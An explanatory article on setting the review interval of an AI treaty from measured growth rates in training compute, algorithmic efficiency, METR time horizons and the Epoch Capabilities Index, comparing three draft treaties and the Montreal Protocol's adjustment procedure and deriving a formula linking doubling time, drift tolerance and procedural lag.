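# How to derive an AI treaty's review interval from measured growth in AI capability

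## What a treaty review is and how often AI treaty drafts schedule one

A treaty review is a scheduled examination, by the states that have joined a treaty (its parties), of how the treaty is working and whether to change it. The review interval is the time between consecutive reviews. The text of several security treaties specifies this interval, and the review is usually held as a meeting of all the parties, called a review conference.

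Published drafts of a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) also have review clauses, and the interval matters more than usual in them because they put technical numbers into law. Most of the drafts limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A threshold is a number in the treaty above which some rule applies, such as a ban on training runs larger than 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to its notes, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, one hundredth of 10^24 FLOP.

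Drafters limit compute because a state can count it before training starts. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use compute as a proxy for capability. As algorithms improve, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP allows more capable models, whereas the 150-kiloton cap on underground nuclear tests in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 still allows the same explosive force.

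A compute threshold may need to be lowered or raised over time. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since a smaller run then yields the same capability. But the same progress lets start-ups and university groups reach capability levels that only large companies used to reach, so a regulator who keeps lowering the threshold ends up supervising all of them. The threshold should rise if society gets better at coping with a given kind of model, or if researchers learn that it was never very dangerous. An indexing rule could make some of these changes automatically by formula; Heim and Koessler mention keeping the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run to date. They still want regulators to be able to intervene, because such a formula cannot account for a better understanding of which models are risky.

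### Measuring, adjusting and reviewing

The word "review" covers three activities that can happen at different intervals. The first is measurement, which means collecting facts about the technology, such as the size of the largest training runs or the test scores of models trained with a given amount of compute. Technical staff can do this monthly or continuously. The second is adjustment, in which the parties change the treaty's technical numbers without amending the treaty and ratifying it again. Someone must have the authority to decide on the change, and some time passes before the new number becomes binding. The third is a political review of the whole treaty, in which ministers and ambassadors consider whether its aims and institutions still make sense. They need not do this for every new model.

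Reviewing a threshold is easily confused with revising it. Heim and Koessler recommend examining whether a compute threshold needs updating "at least every couple of months". *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a survey of treaty proposals, reports this as advice to revise thresholds that often. Checking a threshold six times a year takes a technical office some staff time, but changing it that often would leave developers planning long training projects against a limit that keeps changing.

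Parties can hold political conferences rarely and still keep their thresholds current if somebody has the power to adjust the thresholds between conferences. Otherwise, the thresholds can change only when a conference meets.

### Doubling time

Many quantities in AI grow exponentially: they multiply by the same factor in each equal stretch of time, instead of adding the same amount. Some authors state such growth as a factor per year, others as a doubling time (D), the time the quantity takes to double. Converting one into the other takes a line of algebra. If a quantity multiplies by g in twelve months, it multiplies by g^(t/12) in t months. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time in months:

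D = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A quantity that grows fourfold a year doubles every six months.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. With g = 3, D is 12 × 0.693 / 1.099, or about 7.6 months, which is how long it takes for the same capability to need half as many operations. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and its parties never change that limit. After one year, a developer can lawfully build a model that would have needed 3 × 10^24 FLOP at the outset. The factor rises from 3 to 27 after three years and 243 after five.

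### The review clauses of three drafts

No treaty that caps AI training is in force, so this comparison uses drafts. Three have revision clauses detailed enough to compare. The earliest appears in Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The second, an annotated draft that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in 2025. The third, published in November 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shares much of its wording with the book's draft but gives far more power to the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* restated the third draft's fifteen articles in May 2026. All three drafts start with a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, but they differ in how often that limit can change and who decides.

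| Draft | Who can change a threshold between conferences | Review conference |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | Nobody, until the parties create an agency | At least once a year |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | The agency's head for 30 days, then a majority of a 15-member council | Every three years |
| Scher and colleagues | The technical body's head for 30 days, then the United States and China jointly | Every three years |

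Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty schedules both threshold adjustment and political review at least once a year. Under Article III, the parties meet in Geneva one year after the treaty enters into force, and at least yearly after that, to review the "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Article X provides for a conference, also in Geneva and at least yearly, to review the operation of the whole treaty and discuss changes to both that threshold and a lower one of 10^21 FLOP, above which states must regulate developers. Neither article specifies what majority is needed to change a threshold. Under Article VI, an international agency would take over the adjustments, but the parties commit only to negotiate in good faith about creating one. Until they agree on one, a threshold can change only when the parties meet.

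The two later drafts separate the activities. Each assigns a technical body to propose changes to definitions and safeguards. Under each draft's emergency procedure, the Director-General who heads the technical body may change a compute threshold at once if inaction poses a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, the political organ above the technical body, approves it.

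Whether a tighter threshold lasts beyond thirty days depends on who sits on that council and how it votes. In the book's draft, the council has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. They seek consensus for 24 hours, then decide by a majority of those present and voting. In Scher and colleagues' version, the council starts with two members, the United States and China, and either can veto a tighter threshold, which then lapses after thirty days however good the technical case for it. The thirty-day rule is worded almost the same in both documents but is much weaker in the second, and a negotiator who copied it without checking the voting rule could easily miss this.

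Article XIII of both later drafts authorises the technical body to test models that developers have trained within the limits, and the results inform any decision to revise the thresholds. The book's draft also requires each party to update its register of large chip clusters at least every 90 days. But neither Article XIII sets a date by which anyone must re-examine the compute threshold, so the question of whether 10^24 is still the right number would come up only when an official raised it.

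Political review is less frequent. Article XIV of the book's draft calls for a conference every three years after entry into force to formally take stock of the treaty. All the parties also meet at least once a year in ordinary session to settle the budget and overall policy. Scher and colleagues keep the three-year conference, with all parties invited, but drop the yearly session. Their conference cannot amend the agreement. Amendments take effect when the Executive Council reaches consensus, and other states may only submit recommendations.

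### The five-year convention

Both later drafts cite two older treaties for comparison. The parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, and to the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, hold review conferences every five years. The NPT's parties have never amended it, but have used its conferences to adapt it by consensus. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have agreed on non-binding confidence-building measures at their conferences.

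A five-year review cycle is easier to accept when a treaty's central obligation doesn't depend on a number that goes out of date. Handing a nuclear weapon to another state is the same act in 2025 as it was in 1975. The AI treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, exempts training runs below 10^22 FLOP from any approval or monitoring. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a forbidden capability that takes 10^24 FLOP when the treaty starts will take 10^22 a little over four years later. Unless the threshold is adjusted before then, a developer could reach that capability with a run too small to report, months before the first five-year conference.

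### Reasons given for the intervals

None of the three drafts derives its review interval from measurements. Miotti and Wasil explain that a threshold goes out of date because dangerous systems will need fewer computing resources as algorithms improve and people discover better ways of prompting models. This is a reason to review the threshold, but it doesn't show why the interval should be twelve months rather than six or eighteen.

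The notes to Article XIV in the two later drafts come closer to justifying the interval. They cite the five-yearly conferences as precedent, justify the shorter period of three years on the grounds that AI has been "a field prone to rapid shifts", and add that it may need to be shorter still. This adjustment to diplomatic custom supports an interval below five years, but it would support two years just as well as three. Scher and colleagues use the threefold yearly fall to argue for restrictions on research, but they do not apply that rate to the review clause.

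The drafters call many of their numbers best guesses, and they have an answer to the objection that three years is too long. Their treaties would restrict research on algorithms, which should slow the growth that makes thresholds obsolete, and the emergency power is there for any progress that still occurs. This is a decent defence of holding a political conference every three years, but it doesn't cover how often to check and adjust the thresholds, for which neither text sets a schedule.

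Policy researchers who recommend a schedule disagree by a factor of about six. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) want regulators to review their compute rules at least every year because, they argue, AI moves faster than other regulated fields. Part of the gap between this and Heim and Koessler's "couple of months" arises because Sastry and colleagues mean a review of the whole apparatus, including the methods for detecting violations. Heim and Koessler add that the checks may need to be more frequent if algorithms or the price of computing improve faster. They rightly make the interval depend on a growth rate, but they offer no formula for it. Scholefield and colleagues' treaty proposal has national AI safety institutes revise the threshold but doesn't say how often.

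A treaty's time limits can rest on data, however. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) proposes an agreement that ends after five years unless the parties extend it by two. Finke gives no growth-based reason for either figure, but bases the four-month notice period for withdrawal on how quickly a data centre can be built. Finke imagines a state outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips to match the signatories and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a signatory that had to wait longer than that to leave might lose its lead. The scenario is open to dispute, but if building times shorten, as Finke notes they may, the notice period can be recalculated from the new figure.

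Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies the same approach to the life of an agreement, modelling two rival countries that pause AI development while their stock of chips keeps doubling every six months. With more chips, a country that secretly resumes work catches up sooner, and the other has less time to respond. In the worked example, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months two years later. Deterring cheating therefore takes more and more monitoring, and after month 18.9 the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to the parties. The inputs are illustrative assumptions, not estimates, and halving the cost of monitoring moves the date to month 31.8. Both dates fall before a first conference at month 36.

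Finke calculates a notice period and Gan calculates a lifespan, but nobody has calculated a review interval. The one-year, three-year and five-year intervals that people cite are based on custom and a general sense that AI advances quickly.

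## Choosing what to track and measuring how fast it grows

The quantity to track when setting a review interval depends on how the treaty clause goes out of date. Two clauses written in the same unit can go wrong in opposite directions. A cap on training compute becomes too lax as algorithms improve, while a reporting threshold, which obliges developers to notify an authority of every training run above a certain size, becomes too broad as training runs grow. Suppose the threshold equals the size of the largest current run, and every developer's runs then grow fivefold a year. After two years, the threshold covers developers who use as little as a twenty-fifth of the leaders' compute, and an authority that meant to watch two or three companies has to watch many more.

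Drafters should therefore revise a reporting threshold as fast as training compute grows, and a cap as fast as algorithmic efficiency improves. They can also track capability more directly, with any of three measures. Effective compute combines training compute and algorithmic efficiency in one number. The time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many test results into a single score.

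### Training compute

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the training compute of notable models and fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute against publication date. The slope gives the growth rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The dashboard gives no error range, but a 2025 regression in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found 4.8-fold growth a year, with a 90% range of 4.1 to 5.6, which corresponds to doubling times of 4.8 to 5.9 months.

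Growth can be estimated more precisely from a longer record. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimated that training compute grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% range of 3.7 to 4.6. The estimate for the period since February 2022 was similar, at 4.4, but its range was 1.5 to 11.8, which corresponds to a doubling time of anywhere from 3.4 to 20 months. A treaty office that used only models released since the last review would get a similarly wide range, so it should refit several years of data at each review.

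The fivefold figure is of little use once a cap is in force, because lawful training runs stop growing when they reach it. Clauses about hardware need different rates. By Epoch AI's figures, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, doubling every 1.7 years. If a treaty makes owners register any cluster above a certain computing power, the growth in performance per dollar shows how quickly such a cluster becomes affordable to smaller buyers.

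### Algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency improves when developers need less training compute to reach the same capability. Researchers estimate the rate of improvement in two ways. They can pick a capability level, find the AI models that reached it over the years, and measure how fast the compute requirement fell. Or they can fit a statistical model that relates compute, capability and time across many AI models.

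Anson Ho compared the results in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), which gives Epoch AI's newest published estimate of the rate. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. The compute needed would then halve every 3.6 months, with a range of 2.1 to 12 months. Scher and colleagues cite a lower rate, threefold, in their treaty draft, but Ho lists a 95% range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold for a 2024 estimate of that size. Scher later guessed twentyfold, with an 80% range of twofold to 200-fold.

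This uncertainty greatly affects how long a cap works. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability forbidden by Scher and colleagues' draft will fall under its 10^22 FLOP exemption in a little over four years. That takes two years at tenfold, fourteen months at fiftyfold, and more than six and a half years at twofold.

The estimates vary so much because few models can be compared. Each needs a known training compute, capability score and release date, and companies often keep training compute secret. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, a year. Even without such extreme results, direct comparisons in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gave estimates from twofold to 400-fold a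 year, with a median of about tenfold, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a more cautious range of twofold to sixfold a year.

Some low estimates measure something narrower. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds growth of only 1.6-fold a year, but it holds the training data and model size fixed. A developer under a cap can still improve the data, and Ho thinks better data may account for most of the measured gains. One way to get better data is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities but doesn't create new ones, so a cap is weakest against capabilities that some larger model already has.

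### Effective compute, and how growth rates combine

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference date. If a developer uses 10^25 FLOP and algorithms have become ten times as efficient since that date, the effective compute is 10^26 FLOP.

Because the two parts multiply, so do their yearly growth factors. Fivefold growth in compute and tenfold growth in efficiency make fiftyfold growth in effective compute. Doubling times don't combine so directly, but doubling rates (the number of doublings per year) add up:

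- Compute: log₂ 5 = 2.32 doublings a year
- Algorithms: log₂ 10 = 3.32 doublings a year
- Effective compute: 2.32 + 3.32 = 5.64 doublings a year

At 5.64 doublings a year, the doubling time is 12/5.64, or 2.1 months. In terms of doubling times, the rule is 1/D = 1/D₁ + 1/D₂, where D₁ and D₂ are the doubling times of the two parts. Averaging 5.2 and 3.6 months would give 4.4 months, about twice the right answer. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency growth varies across Ho's range, the combined doubling time runs from 1.5 to 3.6 months.

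This calculation describes the past better than it would describe a world with a treaty, because its two parts are not fully independent. Some algorithmic improvements are worth more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a technique saves a tenth of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

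A developer who scales up therefore gains efficiency from old ideas, and an analyst may count that as new algorithmic progress. If a treaty stopped the scaling, this part of the gain would stop too. Efficiency would still improve, but probably more slowly than tenfold a year. Ho observes that capabilities rose over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. The experiments used runs below 10^18 FLOP, so nobody can yet estimate how large the slowdown would be at a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

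Effective compute suits a treaty that has no cap but requires developers to repeat safety tests when a new model goes well beyond the last one tested. If the treaty has a cap, efficiency alone is the better measure.

### How METR measures time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in a paper by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) and posts results on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

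METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them as they complete each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has succeeded at a task, or nobody has tried it, METR usually relies on an expert's estimate.

An AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve, which shows how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The formula in METR's technical notes simplifies to:

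p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t the length of the task, h the time horizon and β how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. A model with a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 1 should succeed in a third of its attempts at 24-hour tasks and in 80% of its attempts at three-hour tasks. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model works. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

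Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date for models that set a record when they came out, and fits a straight line to the points. Its slope gives the doubling time.

### From seven months to 3.6

METR's estimate of the doubling time has fallen with each major revision. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues put it at about seven months, using models released since 2019. The plot that METR used for most of 2026 showed a doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

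Part of the change is real. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimates a doubling time of about 210 days over the whole record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A trend line that starts in 2019 averages the slow years with the fast ones. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) dates the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The trend for these models is two to three times as steep as for earlier ones on three of the four measures Epoch AI tried, including METR's.

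METR also changed the test. Most tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less. Version 1.1, released in January 2026, added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones, but in February METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the new set "nearly saturated". In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. The November edition added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

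The change from four months to 3.6 looks more like a refinement than a new acceleration. *METR time horizons now 10x year* had already calculated growth of about tenfold a year from the version 1.1 data, which is the same 3.6-month doubling time. A treaty that refers to METR's doubling time should therefore name the edition and the starting year of the trend, or the parties could argue over whether it is seven months or half that.

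### How reliable the doubling time is

The horizon estimated for any one model is much less certain than the trend. Version 1.1 had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR left out the tasks that anyone can find online, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes.

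Two such estimates are too uncertain to give a reliable growth rate. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and came out two and a half months before Opus 4.6. Going from five hours to 12 in that time implies a doubling every two months. But the doubling time is two and a half years if the true figure for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, and 20 days if it was 66 hours.

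A trend line through many models is far steadier than an estimate for a single model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

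If METR has overestimated the length of every task by a factor c, every horizon is too long by the same factor. On a logarithmic plot, this moves the whole line up by log c but leaves its slope, and so the doubling time, unchanged. A treaty clause that applies when horizons have doubled since the last review is therefore much safer from this error than one that applies at a fixed horizon of, say, 40 hours.

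The slope does change if the error grows with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, whose times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. METR's public data are not enough to rule this out. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Models that were crossing that range will have seemed to improve faster than they did. Outside it, the relationship between length and difficulty is close to linear, which is reassuring for today's much longer horizons.

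A more serious doubt is whether the trend holds outside METR's tasks, most of which a computer can score. METR's November tests included some tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would not change the doubling time, but Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon also grew far more slowly than METR's trend from June to October.

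That is a short period at one company. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different absolute levels. For now, 3.6 months is a sound figure for software, machine learning and security tasks with clear answers. Parties who worry about automated hacking or AI research have good reason to track those tasks. The figure is a poor guide to how fast AI is improving at, say, political persuasion.

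This measure also has practical limits. One evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and METR does not test every model. In May 2026 it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November, according to Kinniment and colleagues, and at the current rate they will pass 32 hours within a month. A treaty office that relied on this measure would need a budget for new tasks every year.

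### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one score. This lets Epoch AI compare models that took different tests. In early November 2026, the record was 174, which Claude Fable 5.2 reached on its release, five points above GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). By Epoch AI's figures, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, while models without reasoning have gained only six. The current dashboard gives no error range for this rate, but in December 2025 Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put the rate at 15.5 points a year, with a 90% range of 13 to 18.

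The index rises by adding points and its zero is arbitrary, so it has no meaningful doubling time. At 14 points a year, the record score of 174 would double in 12.4 years. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the differences between models would stay the same, but the record would be 74 and would double in 5.3 years. Celsius also has an arbitrary zero, which is why 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Compute and time horizons have a true zero, so it makes sense to measure how long they take to double.

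Parties can state their tolerance in index points and divide by 14, the number of points the index gains each year, to get an interval in years. Alternatively, they can convert points into doublings of another measure, such as the time horizon. Time horizons double about 3.3 times a year, so one doubling corresponds to roughly 4.2 points. Epoch AI treats both the index and the logarithm of the horizon as approximately linear scales, which makes the conversion reasonable over short periods.

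Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, so nobody can show that a gain from 160 to 165 is the same improvement as one from 170 to 175. The objection is sound and also applies to time horizons. It means the parties shouldn't treat 14 points a year as a law of nature, but they can still agree to meet whenever the score has risen by a certain amount, much as governments tie pensions to a price index that economists dispute.

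The treaty's drafters would have to specify which edition of the index to use. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put GPT-6 Astra's score at 166 in September, and the November newsletter put it at 169. That three-point difference equals about two and a half months of growth.

### Matching measures to clauses

A treaty with several kinds of clause needs more than one of these measures.

| Clause | What to track | Doubling time | Range |
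|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold for the largest models | Training compute | 5.2 months | 4.8 to 5.9 |
| Cap on training runs | Algorithmic efficiency | 3.6 months | 2.1 to 12 |
| Repeat safety tests, where there is no cap | Effective compute | 2.1 months | 1.5 to 3.6 |
| Early review when AI improves at software and security tasks | Time horizon | 3.6 months | About 10% either way in the reanalysis |
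| Early review when AI improves across many tests | Epoch Capabilities Index | None (14 points a year) | 13 to 18 points in the 2025 estimate |

Algorithmic efficiency and the time horizon have the same doubling time by coincidence. Algorithmic efficiency tracks how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, while the time horizon tracks how fast the best models improve, and either rate can change without the other changing.

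All three drafts compared earlier rely on a cap, and a cap depends on the rate researchers know least well, the growth of algorithmic efficiency. That rate is hard to estimate mainly because companies don't disclose how much compute they use, and a treaty can require them to. If the technical body recorded the training compute of every licensed model and gave each one the same tests, it could measure how quickly capability rises beneath the cap. Within a year or two, it would have better data on this than any researcher has now.

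## Turning a growth rate into a maximum interval

To turn a doubling time into a review interval, the parties must also choose a drift tolerance (k) and estimate the procedural lag (L). The drift tolerance is the largest growth in the tracked quantity they will accept before resetting the threshold. The procedural lag is the time from the measurements used in a review to the day the new threshold binds.

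### The formula

Drift is the factor by which the tracked quantity has grown since the parties last set the threshold. If the quantity doubles every D months, then after t months:

drift = 2^(t/D)

Drift stays within k as long as 2^(t/D) ≤ k. Taking the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives t ≤ D × log₂ k. The term log₂ k is the number of doublings the parties will tolerate, which is one if k is 2, two if k is 4 and about 3.3 if k is 10.

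The lag matters because an old threshold stays in force while the parties work on its successor. Suppose technical staff take measurements every 1 January and each new threshold binds on 1 July. The threshold that takes effect in July 2027 rests on data from January 2027 and lasts until July 2028, when those data are 18 months old. With a review interval of T months, the data behind a threshold reach an age of T + L before a new threshold replaces it, so the condition is:

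T + L ≤ D × log₂ k

The longest interval the parties can allow is therefore:

T = D × log₂ k − L

The table below gives the drift for data of various ages. It uses four doubling times: 12 months for algorithmic efficiency at the slow end of its range, 7 months for time horizons as METR estimated them in March 2025, 5.2 months for training compute, and 3.6 months for the latest estimates of both time horizons and algorithmic efficiency.

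| Age of the data | D = 12 months | D = 7 months | D = 5.2 months | D = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 2 | 3.3 | 5 | 10 |
| 36 months | 8 | 35 | 120 | 1,000 |
| 60 months | 32 | 380 | 3,000 | 100,000 |

Halving the doubling time squares the drift. If D falls from 7 months to 3.5, the drift over six months rises from 1.8 to 3.3, but the drift over five years rises from 380 to about 144,000. A mistake about the growth rate therefore matters much less in a treaty with short review intervals.

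If k = 4 and the cap is 10^24 FLOP, the parties accept lawful models as capable as those that needed 4 × 10^24 FLOP when they set the cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took roughly that much compute to train. The data can then be up to 14 months old at D = 7 and 7.2 months old at D = 3.6. A six-month lag leaves a review interval of eight months in the slower case and 1.2 months in the faster one.

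### When no interval is short enough

The next table gives the longest review interval, in months, for several values of k.

| k | D = 7, no lag | D = 7, six-month lag | D = 3.6, no lag | D = 3.6, six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 3.6 | None |
| 4 | 14 | 8 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 23 | 17 | 12 | 6 |
| 32 | 35 | 29 | 18 | 12 |

At the current rate, parties who want yearly reviews and need six months to put a new threshold into force must accept a 32-fold drift. No review schedule can keep the drift within k = 2 with that lag, because the quantity grows 3.2-fold before each new threshold takes effect.

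An interval of 1.2 months is hardly better. If each review takes six months from measurement to binding threshold and a new one starts every 1.2 months, five reviews are always under way at once. Most treaty bodies would want to finish one review before starting the next, so T can't be shorter than L. L can then be at most half of D × log₂ k, which is 3.6 months when k = 4 and D = 3.6 months.

Shortening the lag is the most direct remedy, since each month removed adds a month to the interval. With a one-month lag, k = 4 allows a review every 6.2 months. The parties could instead allow for growth in advance by setting the cap 3.2 times lower than the level calculated from the January data, so that it is right in July. An indexing rule could then keep lowering the cap by formula. Setting the cap in advance and indexing it both work only if the growth rate holds.

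### How long an adjustment takes

Six months would be quick by the standards of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which states phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. That treaty is a natural model for an AI agreement because its adjustments, unlike its amendments, bind every party without ratification.

Under Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol*, the secretariat sends a proposed adjustment to the parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties try to reach consensus and, as a last resort, take a two-thirds vote. The depositary, the UN Secretary-General, then notifies them of the decision. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* reproduces the rule that the change enters into force six months after that notification, unless the decision provides otherwise.

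In practice, more than six months passed between adoption and entry into force. The parties adopted one set of adjustments in Vienna on 7 December 1995, which took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). The notification that started the six-month period came two months after adoption. An earlier set, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), took just over eight months, from 29 June 1990 to 7 March 1991. The Copenhagen adjustments of November 1992 took about ten, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

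With the six months' notice before the meeting, the full lag is 14 to 16 months, even if someone drafts the proposal the day the data arrive. At D = 3.6, the tracked quantity grows 15-fold to 22-fold in that time. Even at D = 7, the growth rate METR measured in early 2025, it grows fourfold to fivefold, so a treaty with k = 4 would have no time left between reviews.

This works for the ozone treaty because its numbers change very little. One of the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered the figure for how strongly methyl bromide, a pesticide, depletes ozone from 0.7 to 0.6, and nobody needed that correction within weeks.

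An AI treaty could keep adjustment by vote without ratification, which is the useful part of the procedure, and shorten the waiting periods. The parties could also combine it with slower changes to the treaty itself. The ozone parties did this in September 1997, when one meeting adopted both adjustments and an amendment, according to the United Nations notification. Domestic law has examples of long and short lags. The United States once imposed a 180-day wait on changes to its computer export limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) points out that in the European Union, the Commission can update the AI Act's compute threshold without a full vote of Parliament. The thirty-day emergency power in the two later treaty drafts is faster still, because a change made under it binds at once.

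### Choosing the drift tolerance

If the parties know roughly where danger begins, they can calculate k from their safety margin. Suppose they believe that models trained with today's algorithms become dangerous at around 10^25 FLOP, and they set the cap at 10^24. A tenfold drift would use up the whole margin, so k can be at most 10.

Nobody knows where danger begins. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this about their own thresholds, which they set low for that reason. A low threshold probably gives a wide margin, but the parties can't calculate how wide it is.

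Test results can narrow this down. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly revise compute thresholds using a broad set of capability tests. The panel would adjust the threshold when a model reaches a given score with less compute than the previous best. Because such tests are imprecise, Al Ramiah and colleagues also recommend a substantial safety margin. Dividing that margin by the likely error is one way to account for the imprecision in the formula. If the margin is tenfold and the tests could be wrong by a factor of two, k falls from 10 to 5, and at D = 3.6 months the maximum T + L falls from 12 months to 8.4.

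The right k also depends on what happens when a threshold puts a model in the wrong category. An outdated cap lets somebody train a model the parties meant to forbid, which is more serious than a university having to report a harmless model because the reporting threshold is outdated. Reasonable values would be k = 3 for the cap and k = 10 for the reporting threshold, and one treaty can review the two on different schedules. If the cap uses D = 3.6, for algorithmic efficiency, and the reporting threshold uses D = 5.2, for training compute, the limits are 5.7 and 17 months before subtracting the lag.

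Choosing k still requires political judgment. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study how an international body might decide which AI chips to control. They decline to name thresholds because these depend on policy goals and risk assessments as well as the state of the technology, and they expect states to keep renegotiating them. A government whose companies lead the field sees them lose business under a tight limit, while one with no AI industry mostly sees the risk. The two governments can agree on every measurement and still want different values of k.

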